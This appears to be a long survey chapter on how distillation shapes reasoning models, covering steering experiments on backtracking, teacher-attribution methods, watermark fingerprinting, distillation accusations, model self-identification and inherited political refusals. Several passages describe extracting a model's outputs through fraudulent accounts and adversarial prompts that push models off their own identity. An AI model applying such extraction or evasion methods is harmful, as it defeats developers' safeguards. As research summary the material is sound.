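Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the backtracking direction in a model that had never been distilled. They compared R1's 8B Llama student with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it came from:

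1. The student wrote 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran these traces through both models and recorded the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.
3. They computed one direction from the base model's activations and another from the student's.
4. They added each direction to each model and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

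The direction from the base model made the student backtrack about as well as the student's own direction did, but neither made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking and that training gave that representation a new use.

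When the researchers checked which words the direction favoured directly, "wait" and "but" did not stand out, so later layers must process the direction before "wait" appears. The direction also outperformed several controls, including directions computed from deductive steps and from the opening of a trace.

In a control test, random noise also made the student write "Wait" more often, apparently without making its text incoherent. The student may be so ready to write "Wait" that many kinds of disturbance trigger it. The direction was also present almost everywhere in ordinary traces, and its strength did not reliably indicate where the student would backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that combine to cause backtracking.

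The null result in the base model depends on the word count, which would have missed any reconsidering that Llama did in plainer words. The Qwen base model in the word-count study sometimes reconsidered that way.

### Steering base models at the right moments

If a base model already has the necessary skills, steering it at the right moments should make it reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a system that does this with pairs of models. The base model generates the text, and a reasoning model trained from it processes the same text. Where the two predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which of 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as verification, should come next. The system then adds the direction for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

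The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base, MATH-500 | Steered base | Reasoning model | Recovery, MATH-500 | Recovery, GSM8K |
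|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% | 93.6% |
| R1's 32B student | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% | 31.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% | 29.1% |

Recovery averaged 76% across four sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero and three tests. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their results give that figure only if QwQ is included. R1's four students alone average about 8%, and the two smallest recovered almost nothing. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

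The effect of steering depended on both the kind of step chosen and the learned directions. For the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the steered model worse than the base.

These results agree with those of Ward and colleagues, although the two conclusions seem to conflict. In both studies, steering largely failed to make a base model behave like R1's students. Ward and colleagues emphasise the signal that the base model already had, while Venhoff and colleagues emphasise the response it lacked. Distillation could reuse that signal and build the missing response.

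A more mundane explanation is that low recovery may partly measure how unfamiliar the reasoning model's register is to the base model. The directions were trained to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. Zero-RL models write much like their base models, so a few directions may be enough to cover the differences. For R1's students, much of what the directions do may be to produce words such as "Hmm". The 32B student's base model needed steering on about 23% of tokens, compared with about 12% for Open-Reasoner-Zero's. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of finding directions could be at fault.

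### Comparing students with their originals

Other researchers have compared a student's internals before and after distillation without choosing a behaviour in advance. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, studied three of R1's Qwen students this way. They trained a crosscoder, a network that breaks down two models' activations into a shared set of features, each active on only a small part of the text. They then compared each feature's strength in the two models.

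Most of the 32,768 features were about equally strong in the base and student models. Some features for self-reflection, often active around "wait", and for checking calculations were nearly unique to the students. Turning up one feature made a student reason at great length about "What is 5-1?" and check its answer several times. The base models also had features that responded to "wait", but Baek and Tegmark could not use them to make a base model correct itself, and think they only detect the word.

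Removing features that were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" made the student much less likely to write those words but had little effect on the base model. However, a smaller effect there was to be expected, because all the removed features were stronger in the student than in the base model.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) modelled how distillation changed the MLPs in R1's 7B student. MLPs are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They replaced the student's MLPs with those of its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained a small add-on at each layer to make up for what was lost. Without the add-ons, the student showed little sign of reasoning. With them, its responses returned to their usual length, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that distillation had added.

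A language model then sorted a sample of the add-ons' features by the text that activated them:

- About 48% looked like features of any language model, such as ones for punctuation.
- Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code.
- Only 8.6% related to reasoning behaviour, for example by promoting "Wait" or by responding when a trace returned to an assumption.

Hesitation words depended on about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened responses by more than half, often without lowering accuracy. The voice thus seems to be a small and partly separate part of what the student learned, as the register reading would predict. But we can't tell from sorting the features whether the student acquired new concepts. Hu and colleagues point out that a feature's examples show what triggers the new computation, and that the base model may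 already have represented that trigger.

### Deleting the voice from a student's weights

A student model's weights permanently store what it has learned, while its activations change with every token. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students of up to about 1 billion parameters with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in small extra matrices. They made the teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model in different proportions, so that some wrote long traces and others short solutions.

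For teachers that still wrote traces, the students' changes shared a small region, covering 5 to 8 of the 16 directions the matrices could hold. In all nine combinations of three students and three pairs of parent models, deleting this region reduced markers such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former rate and made responses much shorter. In most combinations, though, Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect on hesitation from the effect on length. For one pair of parent models, deleting random parts of the student's changes worked almost as well, so the region may contain most of what the teacher had added.

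The exceptions are more informative. One Qwen student lost nearly all its hesitation but still opened 87% of its responses with "Okay". Two students built on OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 59% and 90% of the extra verification they had gained from distillation, even though their markers had almost disappeared. If the paper's measure of verification is sound, those students kept checking without the usual words, which would be hard to explain if the words caused the checks.

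Kim and colleagues also added the region, at double strength, to students of the chat models. These students began to hesitate early in their responses, but the change evidently didn't teach them when to stop, and they rarely reached an answer. Their completion rates, previously between 83% and 95%, fell to 13.5% for one pair and about 0.1% for the other two.

### Reflection in base models

If distillation reuses signals already present in the base model, base models should show some reflection before distillation. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1-Zero. Such moments must have been fairly rare, since DeepSeek counted almost no uses of "wait" early in that training.

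*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, published the same year by Essential AI, tested models partway through pre-training by planting errors in worked solutions and checking whether the models could still reach the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 4 trillion tokens could already correct some of the errors. This is better evidence of a procedure than an "aha" is, because the model had to get past a real mistake. But correcting a planted error is different from spontaneously stopping to look for one.

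*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), a study of how example traces and reinforcement learning interact, summarises related research as showing that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviours a model already has. It also cites a finding that this training helped Qwen models far more than Llama models, so base models probably differ in how much of the relevant behaviour they have before it starts.

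Newer base models are weaker evidence because their training data may include thousands of R1's traces. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before R1, so they can't have learned from its traces. Since R1's release, people have posted large collections of them online, including OpenThoughts-114k, which Baek and Tegmark used. If a base model trained on more recent web pages writes "Wait, let me check" without further training, it may have picked up the phrase from R1. Researchers could test this with OLMo, whose developer publishes its training data, by removing the traces and retraining the model.

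### Following "personas" through a trace

The studies so far look for behaviours such as backtracking. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for what they call personas. Their method comes from earlier work that found directions for character traits, but their eight personas are problem-solving roles: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. They based the roles on Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 account of how people do mathematics.

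For each role, the researchers prompted a model to adopt it ("Respond like a strategic planner") and to avoid it ("Do not plan or outline"). They subtracted the average activations under the second prompt from those under the first to get a direction for the role. If a model wrote a trace first, they used only the text after it. They then measured how strongly each direction was present at every token of a new response, and called the combined record a polylogue. They tested four models, including R1's 14B Qwen student, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

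On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a response and the arbiter direction at the end. To see whether the directions matched the text, the researchers had another language model assign one role to each paragraph, then checked how high that role's direction ranked among the eight. The resulting score would be 1 if that direction always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second.

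| Model | Ranking by direction | Same ranking every time, commonest role first | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 14B student | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

For R1's student, the directions did barely better than a fixed guess. They also predicted whether an answer was correct, but random directions did so about as well. Herrmann and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from particular roles at particular points in a response. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. The smallest gain amounts to about four of the 504 questions per model, and there were no significance tests.

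The study provides little evidence about character. None of its directions represents a value or a self-description, and it doesn't compare R1's student with the original model to see what distillation changed. The directions also don't separate the roles well. Those for solver and verifier lie close to the same line, so they would distinguish poorly between a calculation and a check. Prompting a model to be a planner presumably also changes its tone, and the subtraction keeps that change along with any planning. Herrmann and colleagues say that a polylogue does not imply separate agents or voices, so the study doesn't directly support theories that treat a trace as a dialogue.

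### Style, move or state of uncertainty

Many of these methods can pick out features that respond to particular words rather than to the reasoning around them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features from sparse autoencoders, which break down one model's activations much as a crosscoder does for two. They chose features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote unrelated text that activated them and rephrased real reasoning so that it no longer did, which left no feature that passed every test.

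Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose that "wait" always appears along one direction, while the reasoning that accompanies it varies over $m$ others. An autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ for using features. If $b$ is the size of the varying part, the share of it that the autoencoder keeps is on average at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

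With $\lambda/b$ at 0.5, this limit is 48% for 16 directions but 0.3% for 144. The method can therefore keep the word while losing nearly all the reasoning. The model is deliberately simple, but it gives good reason to doubt that a feature identified mainly from passages containing "wait" represents self-reflection.

Subtracting averages has a similar weakness, because passages that backtrack also tend to sound like someone thinking aloud. Ward and colleagues guarded against this better than most by recording activations before the word "Wait" appeared and checking that their direction did not favour it. Even so, the direction could represent a conversational style, the act of changing course, or an internal signal that something may be wrong, and any of these would make a student of R1 write "Wait" more often.

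Steering a different student could help to distinguish them. Suppose researchers trained one on traces in plain prose that kept every check.

| What the direction represents | Effect of adding it to the plain-prose student | Where it should be strongest without steering |
|---|---|---|
| A style | A chattier tone, with no more checks than before | Throughout conversational text |
| A move | More changes of approach, in plain words | Just before a change of approach |
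| A state of uncertainty | More checks, mostly where the work is doubtful | After likely errors, even in text without hedges |

The direction in base Llama was present almost everywhere in the text and did not reliably predict backtracking, which is some evidence against it representing a specific reasoning move. It could instead represent a conversational style, which would appear almost everywhere in this text because all of it came from a student of R1, whose traces are conversational nearly throughout.

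## Identifying an unknown teacher from a model's traces

Steering works only on models whose weights are available, but anyone who can query a model can collect its text. Students copy their teachers' wording and reasoning moves so closely that the text alone might identify the teacher. Provenance tracing, described earlier, starts from a known teacher and labels single sentences. In attribution, an auditor tries to identify a suspect model's teacher from a list of candidates.

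### Correcting for text that every model finds easy

An auditor could collect text from each candidate and see which text the suspect finds most probable. The trouble is that some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by bringing in a reference, usually an earlier version of the suspect:

1. They put the same questions to every candidate and collect the responses.
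2. They compute the suspect's average loss per token on each response, $\ell_S$.
3. They compute the reference's loss on the same response, $\ell_R$.
4. They average the difference over all questions and rank the candidates by it.

A candidate's score is therefore the average of

$$\ell_R - \ell_S$$

or how much better the suspect predicts that candidate's text than its earlier version did. Invented numbers show why the subtraction matters:

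| Source of the text | Reference's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Llama | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

R1 is the likely teacher because its text is the only text on which the suspect model's loss is much lower than the reference model's. Both models have their lowest loss on Llama's text, so the suspect's low loss there is little evidence that Llama was the teacher.

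Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on 19 students they had trained themselves, each on about 1,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B or gpt-oss-120b. The candidates were these three teachers and a decoy, and the method identified the right teacher for every student. Without the reference, the same comparison was right for two of the seven Llama students and none of the others. The corrected method was still right for every student when the training was in mathematics and the test questions were about programming, so its accuracy did not depend only on familiar problems.

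The signature also appeared early in training. In a test on one small student, the method identified the right teacher after 32 training examples. The first 16 had changed nothing, because the learning rate starts near zero, so a single small update was enough. The student could hardly have fully adopted its teacher's style by then, so the result mainly shows how sensitive the method is.

A teacher's signature depends partly on its instructions. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama write in a special format without revealing that format to the method, the method picked the right teacher for only two of four students. It picked correctly for three when they first showed each candidate teacher some of the student's responses, so that the candidate would write in a similar way. One model can evidently have more than one recognisable manner, as we would expect on the register reading.

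### R1's students, with and without its traces

The harder test used seven public models: R1's six official students and s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that another group trained on R1's traces. Rawat and colleagues gave the method ten candidate teachers, including three versions of Claude, OpenAI's o1 and o3, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. It picked R1 for all seven students on both question sets.

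They then withheld R1's traces and used only its answers. The method picked R1 for none of the seven.

The first result supports the view that R1's signature lies in its traces. Rawat and colleagues cut every response off at 2,048 tokens, while R1's responses averaged at least 3,500 words, so almost all the text the method compared was trace. The second result doesn't show that R1's answers carry no signature, because the method did far worse than chance. Random guessing would have put R1 first in about 10% of comparisons, but the method did so in only 0.5%. R1's answers apparently fitted the students worse than nearly any other candidate's text.

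The likely reason is that the answers were placed directly after the questions. R1's students have learned to write a trace there, so they would give a low probability to a polished answer, whoever wrote it. Scoring R1's answers after a trace would be fairer. Answers can carry a signature, since the method identified all seven of Llama's students and Llama writes no trace. If a teacher's character came along with its voice, it should show in the answers too, but because of where the answers were placed, the result is weaker evidence against this persona reading than it looks.

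Many companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that this puts o1 at a disadvantage in their rankings. They had full traces for only a few candidates, including R1.

### Signatures in grammar

An auditor often lacks a suitable reference, or can see only the suspect model's text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these cases. The method replaces each word in the first 2,000 characters of a response with its part of speech, then counts every run of three to five tags. "Let me start" and "let me check" both become verb, pronoun, verb. It averages the counts for each candidate teacher to form a profile, then drops the 15% of patterns that distinguish the candidates least.

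The correction for general similarity comes from the other candidates. If $D_k$ is the suspect's average distance from candidate *k*, $\bar{D}_k$ the average distance of the other candidates from *k*, and $\sigma_k$ the spread of those distances, the score is

$$Z_k = \frac{D_k - \bar{D}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

and the lowest score wins. Suppose a suspect is 0.50 from R1, while the other candidates average 0.70 with a spread of 0.08. Its score for R1 is −2.5. If it is 0.48 from Llama, where the others average 0.52 with a spread of 0.05, its score for Llama is −0.8. The suspect is slightly closer to Llama, but its closeness to R1 is much more unusual.

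Jang and colleagues tested the method on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training R1's 1.5B and 7B students. For ten of these models, the further training used no additional text from R1. The table shows how many models each method attributed to R1.

| Method | Mathematics (two sets) | Conversation (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical patterns | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Reference-based, using the model from before distillation | 12, 12 | 0, 4 |
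| Reference-based, using R1's student | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Language models judging style | 12, 11–12 | 0–1, 1 |

The third row shows what happens when an auditor picks a reference that had already learned from R1. Most of the signature cancels out.

In the conversation columns, the grammar of R1's students still pointed to R1 as their teacher when they responded to everyday requests, even though they had learned mostly from mathematics and code. This suggests that the voice is not confined to hard problems. It does not show that self-talk spreads into answers, because the first 2,000 characters of such a response are probably mostly trace.

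Formatting could explain some of these results, since gpt-oss labels its channels and Qwen3 puts its thinking between markers. Jang and colleagues removed both from the responses of student models they had trained and listed the most distinctive remaining patterns. Students of Qwen3-8B still wrote "First, let me" and "Hmm, let me", and students of gpt-oss still wrote clipped phrases such as "Compute product". They reported only examples and did not rerun the attribution on the stripped text.

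In a second, more quantitative check, the researchers removed markdown and mathematical markup and varied the length and position of the passage they analysed. In every combination, all 19 students had moved towards their teacher's grammar. Nine of Qwen3-8B's ten most typical patterns remained after the markup was removed, compared with five or six of gpt-oss's and none of Llama's. Llama's steps were still numbered, but without the hash signs its sentences produced different tags. The evidence was most concentrated near the start of a response, where R1 writes phrases like "Alright, so I have".

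### How long a signature lasts, and whose it is

Reinforcement learning did not remove the signature. Jang and colleagues followed 13 series of public models through successive stages of training, and at every stage after distillation the models were still closer to their teacher's grammar than at the start.

Imitating a second teacher had the opposite effect. Jang and colleagues trained each of 18 students separately on 800 responses from each of two other teachers, producing 36 new students. After 40 responses, the method attributed 16 of the 36 students to the new teacher. After 200, it attributed all of them to the new teacher. In a similar experiment, they removed the new teacher from the list at the end of the second round, and the method then identified the original teacher no more often than chance.

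This fits the register reading, as does the chemistry student's loss of "wait", though the experiment did not measure values. It also means a model may have learned from a teacher even if it shows no trace of that teacher.

The result depends as much on the list of candidate teachers as on the method. When Jang and colleagues added R1's other students to the list, their method picked R1 for only one of seven suspect models, because R1's students write much like one another. The reference-based method, given the right earlier model, still picked R1 for six of the seven. A model's grammar is therefore better evidence of its family than of its specific teacher.

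*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in the simpler task of identifying the model that generated a text, rather than that model's teacher. Its classifier identified the correct one of eight model families 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It distinguished the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Paraphrasing whole responses and stripping their formatting and punctuation reduced accuracy on the eight families to 56%, so these changes hide much of a model's style but not all of it.

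Rawat and colleagues leave open whether a student will resemble the model that wrote its training text or a second model that rewrote it. This question applies to R1, which learned from rewritten traces.

### From choosing a teacher to accusing one

Picking the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether any of them taught the suspect model. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest scores and report distillation only if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold that worked best on their own students was correct in 65 of 76 cases. On the seven public students, it was correct in 15 of 28 cases, which is close to chance.

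Setting a new threshold from six of R1's students and applying it to the seventh worked much better, with 26 of 28 correct. So the method can identify a new student of a familiar teacher, but it is less reliable when the teacher is unfamiliar. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without any students of one teacher, then tested those students with that teacher missing from the list of candidates, the method wrongly named another candidate for 5 of the 19. Public disputes tend to resemble this test, because nobody has confirmed students to calibrate on and the real teacher may not be among the candidates. Jang and colleagues' method made no such errors in their version of the test, though it used at most four candidates.

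The difference can be put in terms of odds. A resemblance multiplies the odds that a suspect learned from a candidate by

$$\frac{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{it learned from the candidate})}{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{it did not})}$$

Suppose a student would resemble a candidate teacher this closely with 95% probability if it had learned from that candidate, and with 2% probability if it had not. Seeing the resemblance would then raise a suspicion of 20% to 92%. The second probability is small in a controlled test because the experimenter knows that the student learned from exactly one model on the list. In an open case, a suspect might resemble the candidate because both learned from a third model, because the suspect's developer trained it on web pages full of the candidate's text, or because similar training produced similar habits. If these possibilities raise the second probability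 to 50%, the same resemblance raises the suspicion only from 20% to 32%. These figures are invented, but the second probability is uncertain in real disputes too, because nobody knows how often reasoning models come to sound alike without copying.

A developer can get around this by planting a signature. In the scheme that Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) build on in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a secret key marks a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student that learns from its text picks up a weaker version of the same bias. If the student gives green tokens an average probability of $g$ over $n$ passages, the probability of a value that high in a model that never saw the text is at most

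$$e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, an average of 55% green tokens over 1,000 passages would have a probability below 1% of occurring by chance. Shared training data or similar methods cannot explain the bias, because the key is random. Xu and colleagues improve the scheme by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. On GSM8K, this lowered the probability of a chance result from 0.09 to 0.01 while the teacher remained equally accurate. A teacher's natural style has no key, so there is no comparable calculation for habits such as writing "Hmm".

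### QwQ and Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, three months after R1. According to Marjanović and colleagues, it reasons much as R1 does. Jang and colleagues print a trace that shows the similarity, from a problem about 18 vases of nine flowers each, where "1/3 of them have 3 wilted flowers each". Qwen3-8B begins "Okay, let me try to figure out this problem" and reaches the right total of 144. It then keeps returning to whether "them" means the vases or the flowers, as R1 did with "half that much" on the robe problem. On the same question, gpt-oss checks this once and moves on with "Thus final answer".

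Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 offers a partial explanation. The company started the model's reasoning training with traces from QwQ-32B, its own model of March 2025. This leaves open where QwQ-32B got its style. Rawat and colleagues tested that model using QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024, as the reference. R1 ranked first among the possible teachers by a wide margin on both question sets. Since R1 was released between the two versions, they suggest that Alibaba may have trained the later one on R1's outputs.

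R1 may have been the teacher, but the choice of candidates favoured it. Rawat and colleagues had excluded the Preview because it was too closely related, and none of the remaining candidates wrote responses nearly as long as R1's. R1 might therefore have ranked first even if Alibaba had simply trained its own model to write out its reasoning at greater length.

The Preview came out two months before R1 but already sounded rather like it. The phrase "I've got this problem" appeared in 35 of 200 responses and is close to R1's opening on the robe problem. DeepSeek had put a preview of its own reasoning model online that same November. A likeness between the two families therefore can't show which company borrowed from the other, or whether either did.

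The finding also weakens an earlier comparison by Matos and colleagues, who used QwQ-32B as their example of a model that resembled R1 without having learned from it. If Alibaba did use R1's traces to train QwQ-32B, the resemblance is no longer evidence that reasoning models converge on their own.

### R1-0528 and Gemini

DeepSeek released R1-0528, a later version of R1, in May 2025. Within days Sam Paech, an independent developer who builds language-model tests, reported that it favoured words and expressions similar to those favoured by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another developer thought its traces read like Gemini's. Some people concluded that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's models to Google's as a source of training text.

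A change between two versions of one model is better evidence than a likeness between two companies' models, because anything the versions have in common can't explain it. But the change shows only that something in the later training moved R1's vocabulary towards Gemini's. Traces from Gemini were already in public datasets, including the first version of s1, so R1 could have picked up some of the style from those, or from web text that Gemini had written, without DeepSeek querying Gemini.

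Judging style by impression has also worked poorly when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. Jang and colleagues asked two language models to compare writing styles and allowed them to answer that no candidate matched. With the real teacher removed, one judge still named a remaining candidate for 4 of 19 mathematics students, and the other did so for 6. A fuller test of R1-0528 would use the original R1 as the reference and include Gemini's complete traces among the candidates. Google began replacing those traces with summaries at about the time of the dispute, and neither Rawat and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues included Gemini.

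### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's earlier denial to *Nature*'s referees concerned only R1 and OpenAI's reasoning, not later models or Claude.

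Anthropic's case doesn't depend on a similar style. Rawat and colleagues say that detection in the industry relies on signs such as request metadata and accounts that share internet addresses. Unlike a similar style, these records can show who collected a model's text and how much they collected. They don't show what the collector did with the text, and outsiders can't examine them. Some other claims made in 2026, about Qwen and Kimi, rely on hidden traces that people obtained without permission.

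Rawat and colleagues looked for signs of OpenAI's models in R1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. Their method ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older base model, and a poor reference can make the results badly wrong. When they tested whether the method could identify gpt-oss as the teacher of some Llama students, accuracy fell from 100% to zero after they replaced an instruction-tuned reference with a base model.

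Rawat and colleagues also tested for o1's frequent use of unusual characters, such as typographic bullets. They measured how much worse a suspect model predicted o1's responses when they replaced each of these characters with a code. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for students they had trained on o1, and 0.937 for R1, at least 12 times as large. R1's training was far more extensive than the students', but part of the gap probably comes from using GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, as the reference. When they used the smaller gpt-oss model as the reference instead, the result for gpt-oss-120b dropped from 0.83 to 0.32. They call all their findings on these public cases preliminary.

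A company could run a better test if it knew which of its responses a suspect model's developer had collected and the model's weights were public. It could compare the model's loss on those responses with its loss on similar ones that nobody outside the company has seen. A shared style, or training on other text from the web, should lower both losses about equally. If the loss were clearly lower on the collected responses, none of the innocent explanations would easily account for the difference.

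## Tests of whether the teacher's identity and values come with its voice

Similar wording can show which model taught another, but not whether the student has taken on the teacher's character. Researchers have tested self-descriptions and values separately. R1's official students acquired its voice but almost none of its political refusals. In other experiments, students acquired their teachers' preferences, and even harmful tendencies, from text with no distinctive voice. Whether a teacher's values pass to its student seems to depend heavily on whether both started from the same base model.

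### What students call themselves

An official student that calls itself DeepSeek-R1 may only be repeating DeepSeek's text about the model's identity. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) give a likely example in *R1dacted*. They asked a student how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits". The student began its trace with "Hi there! I'm DeepSeek-R1, an AI assistant", recommended the company's official documentation, and then refused to answer. The greeting addresses a user and contains none of R1's usual hedging or self-talk. The student seems to have reproduced a stock introduction where it normally reasons.

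Students that never saw such introductions would make a better test. One candidate is s1.1, which the group simplescaling trained on R1's traces for 1,000 questions, most of them mathematical. Another is LIMO, from the Shanghai laboratory GAIR. Both started from a Qwen model. s1.1 should identify itself as DeepSeek's model if R1's identity came with its voice, but still as Qwen if the voice is only a style.

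Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it would need care. The sample code from simplescaling starts each prompt with "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", so the prompt already contains the answer. GAIR's prompt contains no name, but LIMO's examples came from several teachers, so a change of name would be harder to interpret.

The LessWrong forum post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports the closest controlled experiment, which used ordinary responses. Researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-32B on responses from different sources and asked each copy who it was. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's responses, the model's answers named Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on responses written by people. Training on Claude Sonnet 5's responses gave nearly the same result (54.0%). OLMo already tended to call itself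 GPT, and training on GPT-4o's responses raised the share of samples in which it did so to 70.5%. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

This seems to support the persona reading, because a name passed between unrelated model families, but OLMo may already have associated Claude's style with its name. OLMo's earlier training data presumably included plenty of web text written by Claude and GPT-4o, often with the model's name attached, so training it to write like Claude could make the name "Claude" more probable. Researchers could check this by training a student on the style of a model that the student's earlier training data never mentioned. If the student still learned the name from responses that don't contain it, a prior association between style and name couldn't be the reason.

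### Kimi as Claude, and Claude as Qwen

Public models often give the wrong name. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude questioned 102 models, and 36 of them claimed to be a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 wrote in its trace, "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Another first-hand survey, *who do llms self identify as*, found that Kimi models mostly said they were Claude.

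The evidence about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is weaker. The blogger ignacyr (2026), in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, reports that K3 calls itself Claude 15% of the time but doesn't describe the test. When accused of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. That reply doesn't rule out distillation from earlier versions of Claude. Kimi K2.5, which also calls itself Claude, came out months before Fable 5, so it must have learned to do so from an older source, which could be Claude's outputs or web text that quotes them.

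Claude Opus 4.8 faced the opposite accusation when it was released in May 2026. It sometimes answered that it was Qwen when users asked in Chinese what model it was. Gjorgjievski (2026) collects the reports in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, a post on the blog of the coding-tool company Kilo. Some users may have been buying access from resellers who passed their requests to Qwen, but one user got the same answer through Anthropic's official service. Others got "Claude" or "DeepSeek", and one got the right name by asking in English.

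Gjorgjievski thinks Claude learned from Chinese web text full of Qwen's introductions, and argues that real distillation would probably produce the same wrong name every time. The OLMo experiment counts against that argument, since students known to have learned from Claude named Claude only about half the time. The web-text explanation is still plausible, because the error varies with language. In *who do llms self identify as*, an Anthropic model called itself Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 in Russian, which a persona with a stable self-description would not do.

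The name a student gives itself is also a poor measure of how much it has taken from its teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used models' mistakes about their own identity to estimate distillation, but Phi-4, a Microsoft model designed to learn from GPT's outputs, did not get the highest score. The paper also lists hallucination as a possible cause of such mistakes. *STEMMA* (2026) tested how firmly models keep to their own names by having other models question them with adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 0% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

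### Refusals on Chinese politics

Values are harder to learn from a single stock sentence, and R1 has one set of refusals that most other models lack. Naseh and colleagues found 10,030 English prompts, on subjects such as Taiwan, the Communist Party and Tiananmen Square, that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 left its reasoning trace empty in every case. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest.

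The researchers then gave the same prompts to R1's six official students and to DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B student | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B student | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B student | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B student | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B student | 0.15% |

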